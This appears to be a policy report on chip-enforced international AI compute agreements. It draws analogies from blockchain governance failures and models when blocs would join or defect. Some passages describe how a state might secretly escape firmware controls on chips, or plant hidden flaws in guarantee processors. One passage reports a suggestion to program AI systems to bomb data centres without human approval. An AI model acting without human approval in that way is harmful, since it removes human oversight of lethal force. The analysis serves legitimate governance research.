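Renewal is likely if the next talks naturally start from the current terms. *Reelection and Renegotiation* (2018) models international agreements this way. A government negotiates while it faces an election, and its successor has to renegotiate from whatever was agreed. In the model, the threat of losing office can make an agreement more likely under some conditions and cause the talks to fail under others. If the same holds for the five blocs, governments would look beyond the next three months when they choose a ruleset. If E accepts a limit of 10^24 FLOP in February, it might have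 to offer something in May to get the limit raised.

Some effects of a ruleset remain even if the blocs replace it on time. If they allow training runs of 10^25 FLOP for one quarter, a developer can finish a model and keep it after the limit falls again. In this respect, a vote to relax the limit is harder to reverse than a vote to tighten it. An update that removes E's key is harder still to reverse, because E cannot vote on the next update.

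A lost quarter might also change who leads in AI. At the growth rate O'Gara and colleagues reported, the largest training runs grow by a factor of at least 1.4 every three months. If a ruleset stops E's runs from growing for a quarter while a rival's continue to grow at that rate, E's largest run ends up about 30% smaller than the rival's. This can happen only if the rule affects the two unequally, for instance if the rival has more ungoverned chips or relies on a method that the ruleset does not count. A limit that holds everyone back may hurt the leader more than the others, because they can catch up.

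How much such a gap matters depends on whether it closes. If E catches up within a year because ideas spread quickly, the stakes of the vote stay small. If E instead falls behind for good and loses 0.05 a year, the total loss at *r* = 0.1 is 0.5, five times the direct value of the better three-month deal. At *r* = 0.02 the loss is 2.5, or 25 times that value, so patience again makes a large difference. There is no evidence yet on how often a three-month delay has a lasting effect on who leads.

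Political scientists study this kind of fear as the problem of relative gains. A state may reject a deal that benefits it because it fears the other side will grow stronger and exploit that strength later. Fearon distinguishes this problem from ordinary bargaining over shares. It blocks an agreement only if the stronger side cannot commit to restraint and the two sides cannot divide the gains in a way that preserves their relative power. He finds little evidence of it in studies of trade talks, where governments bargained hard but seldom seemed to fear later extortion. The fear is more plausible between blocs that regard AI as a source of military power.

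A 2011 experiment shows how such shifts can ruin a bargain. In *The Dark Side of the Future*, Tingley had pairs of participants divide a resource for real rewards. One player proposed a split, and if the other rejected it, both paid a cost and a lottery gave the whole resource to one of them. The players knew that the odds of this lottery would later shift in favor of one of them. Tingley varied the chance of another round, and pairs ended up in the lottery more often when the game was more likely to continue, especially once they had some experience. A player who expected to become weaker had a reason to force the lottery early, because the other could not commit to remaining generous.

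The experiment tests a model of preventive war that Fearon published in 1995, not his later model of treaties. Its lottery also ends the bargaining permanently, whereas blocs that fail to agree in one quarter can try again in the next. The experiment still points to a weakness of short-lived rulesets. They reduce the direct stakes of each vote, but they also let a bloc that has grown stronger demand better terms every three months. A longer lifetime would protect a declining bloc from these repeated demands, but it would also raise the value of winning the vote.

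### Opponents at home

The companies and voters who try to influence a bloc's government may also respond to enforcement. Goldstein and Martin (2000), in *Legalization, Trade Liberalization, and Domestic Politics*, warn that stricter international law can make cooperation harder by changing who takes part in domestic politics. They use "legalization" to mean trade rules becoming more precise and binding, above all with the change from the GATT to the WTO. They accept that this reduces cheating, but argue that governments have to balance that gain against the effects on domestic politics.

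They argue that legalization changes both what interest groups know and what governments have promised. An industry can learn in advance from precise rules that it will face more imports, and from binding rules that the government will find it difficult to protect it afterwards. An industry that might have ignored a vague and flexible agreement therefore has good reason to organise against a precise and binding one before the government ratifies it. Supporters may organise as well, but people who expect a definite loss usually fight harder than people who hope for a gain.

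Goldstein and Martin base their case on the history of the trade regime, where they link changes in how interest groups mobilised to growing legalization. This history can't fully separate enforcement from other causes, because the agreements that created the WTO also covered services and intellectual property and so would have drawn in new industries even with weaker enforcement. But the earlier record supports their caution, since governments cut tariffs deeply under the GATT even though the loser of a dispute could block the findings.

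In *International institutions and interest mobilization*, Poletti (2016) argues that trade negotiations and trade disputes mobilise different groups. A negotiation links many issues in one package, which encourages firms to lobby through associations that represent a whole sector. A dispute concerns a particular barrier, so the firms that make the affected product lobby on their own. The evidence covers disputes started by the United States and the EU, and organisations that were active in trade rounds or attended WTO ministerial conferences. On this account, who mobilises depends partly on the type of procedure, and stricter enforcement need not provoke broad opposition.

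Enforcement also attracts supporters. *Litigation for Sale* describes how firms that want a foreign trade barrier removed tell their government how strong and valuable a case would be and do some of the preparatory work. It draws on interviews with 38 trade experts and an analysis of which disputes governments brought to the WTO. It shows an organised interest in making the rules work, though it does not set out to answer Goldstein and Martin. *The WTO and Domestic Political Disquiet* challenges their worry more directly. It argues that legalization has not gone beyond what domestic politics will accept, and that "judicial activism" is the one real threat. The American complaint that WTO appeal judges had exceeded their mandate led to the end of appeals, which suggests that this threat was serious.

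A vote on chips would give companies even clearer information than a trade rule does. A developer that plans a run of 5 × 10^24 FLOP can see from the draft ruleset that a limit of 10^24 would block the run. Because the vote takes effect without a national law, the developer must persuade its government before the keyholder signs. If Poletti's distinction applies here, a vote on a single number would mainly mobilize the few developers close to the limit, while the founding agreement would concern the whole industry.

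The balance between supporters and opponents might also differ from that in trade disputes. When a government ignores a WTO ruling, other countries can retaliate against its exporters, who then have a reason to demand compliance. Chips that enforce a limit need no retaliation, so exporters would not have this reason to support the limit. Support would have to come from people who worry about the dangers of AI, or from companies that want their rivals held to the same limit.

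Pressure from developers could also make long standoffs more likely. Fearon defends his assumption of only two deals partly by noting that leaders need the consent of ministries and interest groups at home, which can make each new offer very difficult. If E's government has spent months persuading its developers to accept one version of the limit, it may prefer waiting for the other blocs to give way to reopening the argument at home.

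## Mistakes and overrides when votes execute themselves

A government may refuse to carry out a decision because it lost the vote or because the decision contains a mistake. If a treaty's text gave 10^23 FLOP where the five blocs had agreed on 10^24, officials would probably notice and ask before they shut anything down, but a governed chip would apply the wrong figure.

Nobody can yet observe how often this would happen with chips, but votes on blockchains already change software and move money without any official's help. Many of these votes take place in decentralised autonomous organisations (DAOs), whose members hold tokens, usually vote in proportion to their holdings, and let a program carry out the result. A single error can put tens of millions of dollars at risk, so members have good reason to be careful.

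### Tightly and loosely coupled votes

Vitalik Buterin co-founded Ethereum, a blockchain on which anyone can run programs. In a 2017 essay reprinted in *Proof of Stake*, he distinguishes two ways of connecting a vote to the software it concerns. A tightly coupled vote is self-executing, because the blockchain's own program counts the votes and changes the rules. A loosely coupled vote only tells users what the voters want, and each user then decides whether to install the new software. This resembles a compliance-dependent decision, except that a user who ignores the vote breaks no law.

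Buterin argues that tight and loose coupling would have the same result if changing software took no effort, since a minority could always install a version that cancels the change. In practice, the minority has to organise a "hard fork", a switch to software with incompatible rules, and the blockchain splits in two if other users stay behind. Organising a fork takes great effort, so the majority's change usually prevails under tight coupling, whereas under loose coupling the old rules stay in place until enough people act to change them.

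He prefers loose coupling mainly because people can disregard a bad result. Turnout in token votes is low, so someone who buys or borrows a small share of the tokens can decide the outcome. If users believe this has happened in a loosely coupled vote, they can agree to ignore the result. The organisers of one Ethereum poll left out votes from the known addresses of exchanges, which hold other people's tokens. A tightly coupled system cannot easily exclude votes this way, because the same voters would have to decide whom to exclude.

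Buterin is also sceptical of writing permanent limits into code to restrain later votes. Even a limit as simple as Bitcoin's maximum of 21 million coins could be evaded. A majority could create a second currency of 21 million units and make it interchangeable with the first, doubling the supply in a way that people would recognise but the code would not detect. He does accept tight coupling for a few numbers that need frequent adjustment, such as the ceiling on how much activity Ethereum processes at a time. The limit on training runs is such a number, but a complete firmware revision is not. In the summary of his *Notes on Blockchain Governance* (2019), he concludes that tightly coupled voting is "overrated".

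In a 2021 essay, he concedes that some programs cannot do without it. If an attacker gains control of the votes that govern a blockchain, the other users can copy the blockchain and continue without the attacker. But if a program holds outside assets, such as deposits in another currency, copying the program does not copy those assets. AI chips are also outside assets. E could copy the ruleset and rewrite it, but its chips would reject the copy. A vote on chips would therefore be more tightly coupled than a vote on a blockchain's own rules.

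The Block's *Vitalik Buterin calls for 'different and better' DAOs beyond token-holder voting* (2026) reports that Buterin expects people who have to make decisions every week to take part eagerly for a month and then lose interest, even in staying informed. Keyholders are paid officials, so they would presumably keep taking part. But with update lifetimes of one to three months, they would sign many routine renewals and might check later ones less closely.

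### The DAO and the users who reversed it

In 2016 a program called The DAO ran on Ethereum as an investment fund. Members paid in ether, Ethereum's currency, and were to vote on which projects to finance. In June somebody exploited a programming mistake to take ether worth about $50 million. Todd pointed out at the time, in *The Ethereum DAO Bailout Needs A Coin Vote*, that Ethereum itself was working correctly. No vote was at fault either. The fund's programmers had translated the members' agreement badly, and Ethereum executed the faulty program as written.

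The fund's rules happened to keep the ether out of the taker's reach for several weeks. Meanwhile, Ethereum's developers wrote a new version of Ethereum's own software, which moved the ether to a program from which members could withdraw it. They also consulted an informal poll, in which holders of only 4.5% of all ether took part. On 20 July 2016 most users installed the new version. Others refused because they thought a blockchain's record should never be rewritten, and kept the old version running under the name Ethereum Classic.

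So a loosely coupled decision rescued people from a self-executing program. It also gave a lot of influence to the people whose opinions users followed. Todd complained of heavy pressure to support the fork, including from the developers and Buterin himself. *Blockchains should not be democracies* presents the split that followed as a safeguard, because developers have a reason to govern well when they know that dissatisfied users can leave.

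### Compound's nine days

Compound, a lending program on Ethereum, rewards lenders and borrowers with COMP, a token that also carries votes. In September 2021, COMP holders approved Proposal 62, which replaced the equal division of rewards between lenders and borrowers with ratios that voters could set. It took effect on 29 September, and within hours the program was offering some users far too much COMP. About 280,000 tokens were at stake according to NewsBTC's *Compound Finance suffers bug*, worth $80 million according to The Block's *Compound bug leaves $80 million in COMP at risk of being misrewarded* (2021).

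The mistake was in the code, and nobody objected to the decision itself. The code ran exactly as written, and no one had the authority to stop it. According to BeInCrypto's *Compound Finance passes proposal to fix COMP distribution bug*, any correction needed two days of review, three of voting and two more of waiting. Blockworks explains that this procedure was meant to keep anyone from rushing malicious code through and to remove the founding company from the main decisions. Proposal 62 had passed through the same procedure with the mistake still in it.

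While the voters waited, tokens worth another 68.8 million dollars entered the pool from which the program was overpaying, as Crypto News Australia's *DeFi Protocol Compound Finance Looks to Restore Confidence by Passing Repair Bug* reports. That brought the total exposed to nearly 150 million. Compound's founder, Robert Leshner, could only ask the recipients to keep 10% of the tokens and return the rest, and warn that Compound would otherwise report the money to the US tax authorities as income. Some people did return their tokens, but Fortune (2021) quotes one recipient who claimed to have been about to do so and decided, after the threat, to keep everything.

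The repair took effect on 8 October, nine days after the fault appeared. Compound (2021) records 1,037,107 votes in favour and none against. Two days earlier the proposers had cancelled a cruder measure that would have suspended all rewards. The final version let unaffected users keep claiming theirs, and it avoided making claims fail outright because outside firms had built their own software on Compound's. If the five blocs found a fault in a ruleset, they would face the same choice between a quick general stop and a slower repair that avoids disrupting everyone who relies on the chips.

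Four keyholders could sign a repair within a day if they agreed on it, so they would not have to repeat Compound's delay. But they would also lack its protection against a hasty or malicious update.

### Juno's missing tokens

The blockchain Juno began by giving tokens to holders of a related currency. One recipient, Takumi Asano, received about three million, and other members accused him of exploiting a loophole in the distribution. An early proposal, described by Blockworks, would have left him 50,000. In the spring of 2022 the members went further and voted to move the disputed tokens to an account under the community's control. Benzinga's *Copy-Paste Error Sends $36M In Crypto To Wrong Wallet* reports that 71% of the vote was in favour.

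The code ran automatically a few days later, on 4 May, and sent the tokens, then worth about 36 million dollars, to an address that nobody could use. Andrea Di Michele, a member of the development team, said he had sent the programmers the right address with a transaction's identifying code just below it, and they copied the wrong line, according to Crypto News Australia's *Typo Sees $36 Million in Seized Whale JUNO Tokens Sent to Wrong Wallet*. More than 120 validators, the operators who keep Juno running, could have read the upgrade before they ran it, but apparently none of them spotted the error. One later admitted that they should have checked the code, according to Web3 Is Going Just Great's *Juno accidentally transfers $36 million in seized funds to inaccessible wallet address*.

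The loss came from a mistake in translating the decision into code, not from the majority's decision to confiscate a member's property, about which people can reasonably disagree. The remedy was another vote, to rewrite the record and move the tokens to the intended account. *Juno Unexpectedly Transferred $36 Million in Cryptocurrency to Wrong Wallet Address*, by the security firm Safeheron, reports 97.55% in favour, but it is not fully reliable, since it blames Asano for the copying error.

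Communities still overturn what their programs have done. *Legitimate Overrides in Decentralized Protocols* (Elem and Talmon, 2026) describes a May 2025 vote on the blockchain Sui, in which holders of 90.9% of the voting stake approved recovering $162 million that validators had frozen after a theft. In December 2025, users of Gnosis Chain adopted a hard fork to recover $9.4 million. Elem and Talmon also measured how long people took to contain the damage in 52 well-documented emergencies. The median was about 30 minutes where a few keyholders could act alone. Votes took days or weeks, and the Gnosis fork took about 30 days.

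Only five of the 52 cases involved a vote, and most of those concerned recovery after somebody had already contained the loss. In the DAO, Juno, Sui and Gnosis cases, the money also stayed where it was while people argued, and they could put it back by changing a record. Chips would lack that advantage, because if a faulty ruleset stops a training run for a month, correcting it later lets the run resume but doesn't recover the lost time.

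### How often the code departs from the decision

Compound and Juno became famous because the sums were large. *Mind the Gap* (Cai, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gives a sense of how common such errors are. It examined 10,190 proposals that 358 DAOs on Ethereum had already executed. Software simulated what each proposal's code did, and a language model then looked for a passage in the written description that covered each action. This process flagged 671 proposals. The researchers checked these by hand and confirmed that in 544, about 5% of the total, the code did something materially different from what voters had read. They classed 69 as malicious and 475 as careless.

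In a typical careless case, the proposer wrote only a few words, or described an "update", and left out actions that the code then performed. Such omissions rarely caused an immediate loss. Their rate is also uncertain, because the simulation failed for about a tenth of the proposals and 127 flagged cases remained ambiguous. In a separate collection of 3,864 proposals, two experts judged 893 (23%) to be mismatched. The rate evidently depends a good deal on which organisations one samples and how complete a description has to be.

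Neither figure is a forecast for the five blocs, which would pass a few rulesets a year and could employ engineers to read every line. A token holder may face a proposal every week and usually cannot read code. But ministers would still agree on a text, keyholders would sign a file, and the chips would check only the signatures, so the file could differ from the text. The blocs could borrow the remedy of Cai and colleagues and run each file on test chips before signing, to see whether it does what the text describes.

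Someone with the power to stop a faulty decision helps only if they are paying attention. *On Exercising Governance Power in Decentralized Autonomous Organizations (2026)* reviews 16 attacks that abused DAO voting systems. In every case, a trusted party with a veto could have prevented the damage. One of the organisations, Yuan Finance, had such a party, but it let the harmful proposal through.

### One faulty update on millions of machines

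On 19 July 2024 the American security firm CrowdStrike sent a faulty file to Windows computers running its software. As a signed ruleset would, the file came from the authorised sender through the normal channel, so the computers accepted it, and then they crashed. CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes, but by then, Microsoft estimated, about 8.5 million machines had failed. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights, and hospitals and banks lost some of their services.

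CrowdStrike had tested its files with a checking program, but that program was faulty. The firm had also sent the file to all its customers at once, and later promised to release such files in stages. A signature would not have helped, because it proves who approved a file, not that the file works.

Buterin calls this kind of event a common-mode failure. An aircraft with four engines is safer than an aircraft with one, but not if the same factory built the same defect into all four. He is writing about blockchains whose computers all run the same program. He also thinks it helps that Bitcoin's developers mostly speak English and its miners mostly speak Chinese, because the two groups think somewhat separately and are less likely to make the same mistake.

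When each government carries out a treaty decision itself, this kind of separation arises without planning. Governments also act at different times, as they did with the uncontested change to the export lists. If the first bloc to apply a new limit finds that the wording also stops weather-forecasting computers, the others can correct their own rules before they suffer the same harm.

But separate implementation also creates more opportunities for error, because five ministries have to translate the decision instead of one team of programmers. Suppose each translation has a 5% chance of containing a serious mistake, independently of the others.

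| | One ruleset for all five blocs | Five national translations |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that at least one bloc is harmed | 5% | 23% |
| Chance that all five are harmed | 5% | about 1 in 3 million |
| Average number of blocs harmed | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The average harm is the same, but separate translation makes a failure somewhere much more likely and almost rules out a failure everywhere. Real mistakes would not be fully independent, since all five ministries would start from the same text and might copy one another. A shared ruleset also lets the blocs pool their best engineers, which could bring the 5% chance of a mistake well below what any one ministry would achieve. For ordinary faults, a shared ruleset might therefore be the better choice. It is the worse choice if a simultaneous failure does more than five times the damage of a single failure, as it might when no bloc has working chips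 left to lend to the others.

Chips would not all change at once either. In the earlier example, a cautious operator can keep the old ruleset for two months and watch what happens to the others. But every operator would rather let somebody else go first. A bloc that waits also keeps the higher limit, so its rivals may doubt that it is waiting out of caution. Once the old ruleset expires, every operator needs the same file, and a fault that appears only after long use may still be undiscovered.

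### When the repair cannot reach the chip

CrowdStrike's faulty update made many computers crash every time they started, so they could not download the correction. Technicians had to go to them and delete the file by hand. Repairing a governed chip this way would be harder, because opening its FlexHEG enclosure would erase the secret keys, even if a repair crew opened it.

Owners could not return to the previous ruleset either, because the protection against older firmware that keeps E from undoing a vote would also block them. The blocs would have to reissue the old rules under a new version number, with four new signatures. Even that could fail if the fault were in the firmware that reads the clock or checks signatures, because the chip could reject every file it received, including the repair. Engineers can reduce this danger by giving the chip a small permanent program whose only task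 is to accept signed updates, but that program has to be right from the start because no update can correct it.

Blockchain users who dislike an override can copy the software and leave, as the supporters of Ethereum Classic did, and token holders can usually sell. A state can do neither with chips that are installed in its data centres and that its hospitals may depend on. But it has engineers, police and diplomats, and other governments have many reasons to stay on good terms with it.

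The repairs at Compound and Juno passed almost without opposition, probably because hardly any voter gained from the faults. Rivals in AI might oppose a repair because they benefit from the fault. If a mistake in the ruleset disables only a type of chip that E uses, E needs three other signatures to correct it, and each month of delay sets E's developers back. The other blocs could delay the correction without refusing it by asking for more time to test it, which would be a reasonable request after a faulty update.

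## The decision to join: assurance gained and discretion lost

Before the five blocs can vote, each has to decide whether to put its chips under a shared ruleset. Self-execution makes joining more attractive in one way and less attractive in another. E would no longer have to wonder whether A will apply a limit that hurts A's developers, because A's chips would apply it. But E's own chips would also apply limits that hurt E. E cannot have the first effect without the second, because both come from the same mechanism.

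### What joining is worth

In the loss model used earlier, where carrying out a decision would mean a loss of 2, 6 or 20 for E, its average loss is 4 under a treaty, because it can refuse the more harmful decisions, and 7.67 under self-execution. To include E's gains, again with invented numbers, suppose that its rivals' restraint is worth 10 to E for each decision. Governed chips guarantee that restraint, while under a treaty the rivals comply with probability *q*. Joining the treaty is then worth 10*q* − 4, and joining the self-executing arrangement is worth 10 − 7.67, or 2.33.

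Self-execution is better for E only if *q* is below about 0.63. If the rivals comply half the time, the treaty is worth 1 and E should prefer the chips. If they comply nine times out of ten, the treaty is worth 5, and E would be giving up its power to refuse in exchange for assurance it mostly already has. The threshold rises with E's fear of its rivals. If their restraint is worth 20 to E, self-execution is better whenever *q* is below 0.82.

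E may do better by staying out than by accepting either offer. If E's absence means that there is no agreement and no restraint, staying out is worth 0, which is still better than a treaty that the rivals keep less than 40% of the time. If there is a 30% chance that the rivals hold back anyway, staying out is worth 3, which is more than self-execution or the treaty at *q* = 0.5. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) argues that the United States and China can reduce AI risks on parallel tracks, each acting because it considers this essential to its own security, regardless of what the other does. A government that believes this about its rivals has little reason to give up discretion for a guarantee.

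The example flatters self-execution in one respect, because it assumes that the chips hold the rivals for good. In the loss model, E leaves when a decision would cost it 20, and rivals with the same losses would leave too. Such rivals would carry out one treaty decision in three and accept two chip decisions in three. The treaty would then be worth −0.67 and self-execution −1, so E should join neither. If restraint is worth 20 instead of 10, the values become 2.67 and 5.67. Among similar states, then, self-execution pays only when they have a lot to fear from one another. (This version is somewhat too harsh, since a rival that leaves would need years to replace its chips.)

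E may also be able to get assurance through verification. *Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, argues that without verification states may be unable to make deals they would otherwise want, as in the Prisoner's Dilemma. It cites the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987, which new ways of verifying missiles helped to make possible at the end of the Cold War. In the joining example, inspections that raise *q* from 0.5 to 0.7 raise the value of the treaty from 1 to 3. E would then prefer the treaty, and would keep its power to refuse. Harack and colleagues judge that nobody can yet verify rules about computation in data centres, but that five years of serious effort could change this. Aarne is one of their many co-authors, so the two studies are not fully independent.

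Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, reasons from past treaties that states will probably want a plausible way out of an agreement, because their view of AI's risks and benefits is likely to change faster than in other policy areas. But he expects a government that strongly believes AI is dangerous to care less about sovereignty. Fear of nuclear war led states to accept international inspections they might otherwise have rejected as too intrusive. In the joining example, that belief about AI would raise the value of the rivals' restraint well above 10.

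### When defection pays

An agreement is worth joining only if the other members are likely to stay in it. Aarne and Petrie examine this with a model of two rival blocs, which can either keep an agreement on AI or secretly break it to get ahead. Once one bloc discovers that the other has defected, both race. The model gives the agreement a value of 1 to each bloc and compares this with what the first defector can expect. Neither gains by defecting if

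U(W) × (1 − P(doom)) × P(W | D) < 1.

U(W) is the value of winning the race, P(doom) is the chance that the race ends in a catastrophe for both, and P(W | D) is the chance that the first to defect wins. Losing the race and a catastrophe both have a value of 0.

In Aarne and Petrie's main case, winning is worth 1.5 and the chance of catastrophe is 0.1. The agreement then holds if P(W | D) is below 1 / (1.5 × 0.9), or 0.74, so defecting makes sense only if a bloc's odds of winning are better than about three to one. They chose 1.5 as a compromise. A state that valued territory and resources in proportion to their size might put winning at 2 to 10, while one that mainly wanted to keep what it has would put it near 1. They base the 10% on a 2023 survey of 2,778 machine learning researchers, whose median answer was at least a 5% chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction, and on their reasoning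 that the risk must be higher if states do not coordinate.

The result depends heavily on the value of winning. If that value is 2, the limit falls from 0.74 to 0.56, which a modest head start could exceed. The chance of catastrophe would then have to rise to about a third to return the limit to 0.74.

Aarne and Petrie also state that cooperation is stable whatever the defector's chance of winning if P(doom) is greater than 1/U(W). Their own inequality gives a different condition. Even a defector that is certain to win gains nothing if U(W) × (1 − P(doom)) is below 1, which means that

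P(doom) > 1 − 1/U(W).

The two conditions agree only when winning is worth exactly 2.

| Value of winning, U(W) | Chance of catastrophe needed, as printed | Chance of catastrophe needed, from the inequality |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 0.75 |

When winning is worth less than 2, the printed condition is stricter than necessary. Above 2 it is too lenient, which could mislead a government. If winning is worth 4 and the chance of catastrophe is 0.3, the printed condition suggests that nobody would ever defect, but a bloc with an even chance of winning would expect 4 × 0.7 × 0.5, or 1.4, from defecting. The error does not affect the limit of 0.74, which comes from the inequality itself. Aarne and Petrie caution that a bloc that was sure to win could slow down and race more safely, so in practice no fixed level of danger rules out defection entirely, even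 under the corrected condition.

They also doubt that a state would consider defeat by a rival as bad as a catastrophe, since it would presumably rather be conquered by humans than destroyed by AI. The effect on the result depends on which of the two values is wrong. If defeat is worth 0.3 instead of 0, the limit in the main case falls to 0.68, because a defector has less to lose. If defeat stays at 0 but a catastrophe counts as −1, the limit rises to 0.81.

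*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models the leader and the laggard separately and allows a catastrophe to be worse than defeat. Each state chooses between pausing and racing, and a race carries a 15% risk of catastrophe. If both fear the catastrophe enough, both pause. If they are nearly level and fear it less, both race. In between, both may be willing to pause, but only if each trusts the other to do so. In a fourth outcome, the leader pauses because it has a comfortable lead, and the laggard races because it sees a small chance to overtake. Aarne and Petrie's symmetric model has no equivalent of this outcome. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues' paper is a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, and two of its authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence (AI that greatly exceeds humans in virtually all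 economically relevant fields).

Some researchers reject the assumption that winning is worth more than an agreement. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that racing is dangerous even for the winner, and gives each state 5 for mutual restraint but only 3 for racing while the other holds back. On Aarne and Petrie's scale, racing alone would be worth 0.6, so no state would want to defect and nobody would need chips to prevent it. These values express an argument and are not measurements, so a government's decision to join would depend on whether it believes the argument.

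Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, find that restraint can arise without any agreement. They model two firms that choose how fast to develop AI while safety research advances at a steady pace, and the risk of disaster grows as the leading firm gets further ahead of safety research. Both firms race when the risk is low, and the leader waits for safety research to catch up when it is high. At intermediate levels of risk, either racing or restraint can persist, and an agreement might be most useful there because it could move both firms from racing to restraint. The model also supports Aarne and Petrie's emphasis on detection. If a firm can hide its progress for longer, it can build a larger lead before its rival responds, so restraint is harder to maintain. The model assumes firms that maximise profit, though Fudenberg and Koh think the results might apply to the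 United States and China.

### Secret escape or sudden collapse

Given this model, Aarne and Petrie think that a ruleset-based agreement, in which the chips enforce the rules, is probably less stable than a verification-based one, in which the chips only report what they do. In a verification-based agreement, any state can break the rules at once, but so can its rival as soon as it notices. The defector's chance of winning therefore stays close to one half. In a ruleset-based agreement, a state must first find a way around the restrictions. If it does so secretly, its rival remains restricted even after discovering the breach, which gives the defector more time to build a lead.

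The difference could be large. As an invented example, suppose that staying in an agreement is worth 1 to a state and winning a race is worth 1.5. If the first state to defect from a verification-based agreement has a 55% chance of winning a race with a 30% chance of catastrophe, defecting is worth only 0.58. If a state escapes from a ruleset with a 90% chance of winning and a 10% chance of catastrophe, defecting is worth about 1.2. So no state gains by defecting under verification, although every state can do so on any day, while the rare state that finds a way out of a ruleset will be tempted to use it.

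The harm from a one-sided escape would depend on the method. If a state has to open and modify its chips by hand, it can free only a few at a time, and others may notice. A flaw in the firmware could let the state free a very large number quickly. Aarne and Petrie fear that the state could then refuse to sign any change to the ruleset, leaving its rivals' chips restricted. They think even the possibility of this might make such agreements unacceptable to key states.

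The danger is greatest when every signatory has a veto. If E escaped in the five-bloc example, it could not keep the others locked by refusing to sign, because A, B, C and D have the four signatures needed to lift the limit. E's head start would last until they discovered the escape, signed a new ruleset and restarted their training runs. Two blocs that escaped together could still block the other three from lifting the limit. The rule that lets the other blocs outvote E therefore also protects them from E. A bloc that demands a veto for its own safety makes itself more vulnerable if another member escapes alone.

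The case for enforced rules is that they prevent a sudden collapse. If a verification-based agreement failed, states could immediately use their large numbers of unrestricted chips for everything it had prohibited. Aarne and Petrie call this a compute overhang. A ruleset avoids it because withdrawing does not free a state's chips.

Plan A, a recent proposal, shows how large the overhang could become. The United States and China would agree on what Axios' *First look* (2026) describes as a "verified slowdown". According to 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, this would delay superintelligence until around 2040. The plan aims to restrain software while the supply of chips keeps growing. Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* calculates that total computing power would grow about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. The group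 behind the plan estimates that each tenfold increase would make an uncontrolled burst of AI improving AI about five times faster. If the deal broke down in 2033, a year's worth of progress might take about two weeks. If it broke down in 2040, the same progress might take less than a day. These figures extend one group's estimates far beyond anything observed.

Plan A is meant to deter a breakdown by letting each side disable the other's new chips. American chips would need regular "continue" messages from China, and Chinese chips would need them from the United States. Forethought doubts that the injured side would carry out the threat. If the United States broke the deal and China disabled American chips, China would expect to lose its own as well, and its chance of winning the race might fall. Hesitating for even a few days could be too long. Forethought suggests programming AI systems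 to bomb the offender's data centres without human approval. The punishment would then be self-executing too, which would make a mistaken accusation far more dangerous than a faulty ruleset.

Aarne and Petrie note that a more dangerous collapse might also make a verification-based agreement more stable, because states would have more reason to avoid it. That danger may restrain a government that weighs the consequences before leaving, but it offers little protection against a false alarm or a new government that does not believe in it. The post *five counterintuitive insights from plan a*, by one of the plan's authors, reports a colleague's estimate of a 50% chance that such a deal would break down or seriously degrade within ten years, and puts the risk of a secret project overtaking the deal at about 20%. These are personal judgements about one plan, but they suggest that a design that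 protects mainly against secret escape may neglect the more likely failure.

The choice between the two designs therefore depends on how quickly a defector could turn its advantage into a decisive one. If that takes months, states can verify a violation and respond without giving up control of their chips. If it takes hours, a response would come too late, and only rules already enforced on the chips would help. Aarne and Petrie thought in April 2025 that a decisive move within hours was not particularly plausible. Forethought believes that after years of building up chips, a secret project might need only a week. Most published proposals rely on inspection. Of the eight that Koopmanschap and Barten compared, seven include on-site inspectors, four include kill switches and three include licences built into firmware.

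### Four kinds of state

The joining example can also show why states would judge the same offer differently. The table again uses this report's own invented values, with decisions that impose a burden of 2, 6 or 20. The leader loses 1 for refusing a decision and 8 for leaving, the same as the strong bloc in the earlier example. The importer loses 12 and 30, the same as the weak state, and the lagging rival loses 5 and 15, the same as E. The chip producer loses 5 and 8, because it controls part of the supply chain.

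| State | Worth of rivals' restraint | Average loss under a treaty | Average loss under self-execution | Prefers self-execution to a treaty if *q* is below |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leading AI state | 6 | 1 | 5.33 | 0.28 |
| Lagging rival | 14 | 4 | 7.67 | 0.74 |
| Chip producer | 10 | 4 | 5.33 | 0.87 |
| State that imports all its chips | 10 | 6.67 | 9.33 | 0.73 |

With these values, the leader is the hardest to persuade, although its restraint matters most to the others. It gains less from holding back rivals who are already behind, and it loses little by refusing treaty decisions. Finke puts the American lead over China at around seven months. Aarne and Petrie suggest that a leader with an 80% chance of winning might still join, but in their main case it would expect 1.5 × 0.9 × 0.8, or 1.08, from racing, slightly more than the 1 it gets from an equal agreement. It would join if it put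 the chance of catastrophe above 17%, or if the laggard offered enough concessions. The laggard would still gain from an agreement after making some, because with a 20% chance of winning it would expect only 0.27 from a race.

The country in the lead would probably prefer verification to an enforced ruleset. If a verification-based agreement collapsed, that country would still have the most unrestricted chips, whereas a rival that secretly escaped a ruleset could wipe out its lead. But the leading country keeps this advantage only if the agreement preserves its lead in computing power. Forethought calculates that under Plan A, the United States would go from having ten times China's computing power to less than twice as much by 2040. If the deal then broke down without either side disabling the other's chips, the United States would restart the race in a weaker position than if it had never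 joined.

The lagging rival's main reason to want enforced rules is the leader's large stock of unrestricted chips. Aarne and Petrie expect the rival to push for a guarantee of the balance of power, such as shared technology or a mutual veto, while it still has the military and economic strength to bargain. The leader would much rather keep developing its technology and promise not to use it against others. But if Roussel and colleagues are right that a laggard may race while the leader pauses, the leader also has something to gain from rules that bind the laggard's chips.

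A laggard will also ask who designed the hardware. Aarne and Petrie recall speculation that the US National Security Agency deliberately weakened two American encryption standards. A hidden flaw in a guarantee processor could similarly let one side escape its controls or shut down the other's chips. They suggest putting two processors in each device, one from each bloc, and locking the device if their outputs differ. Inspectors could also take apart a random sample of finished chips. Testing one in a thousand would give them a 63% chance of catching at least one of 1,000 compromised devices. Without such checks, the laggard would give up its discretion and still lack the assurance it was meant to get in return.

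A state that makes processors or fast memory can leave more easily than one that imports chips, but it still needs the packaging that joins processors to memory. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, TSMC dominates this step, with no alternative at comparable scale. A state that hosts TSMC or one of the three memory makers has great influence over whether governed chips get made, so it can demand favorable terms before it joins. Its influence shrinks once other states have installed enough governed chips.

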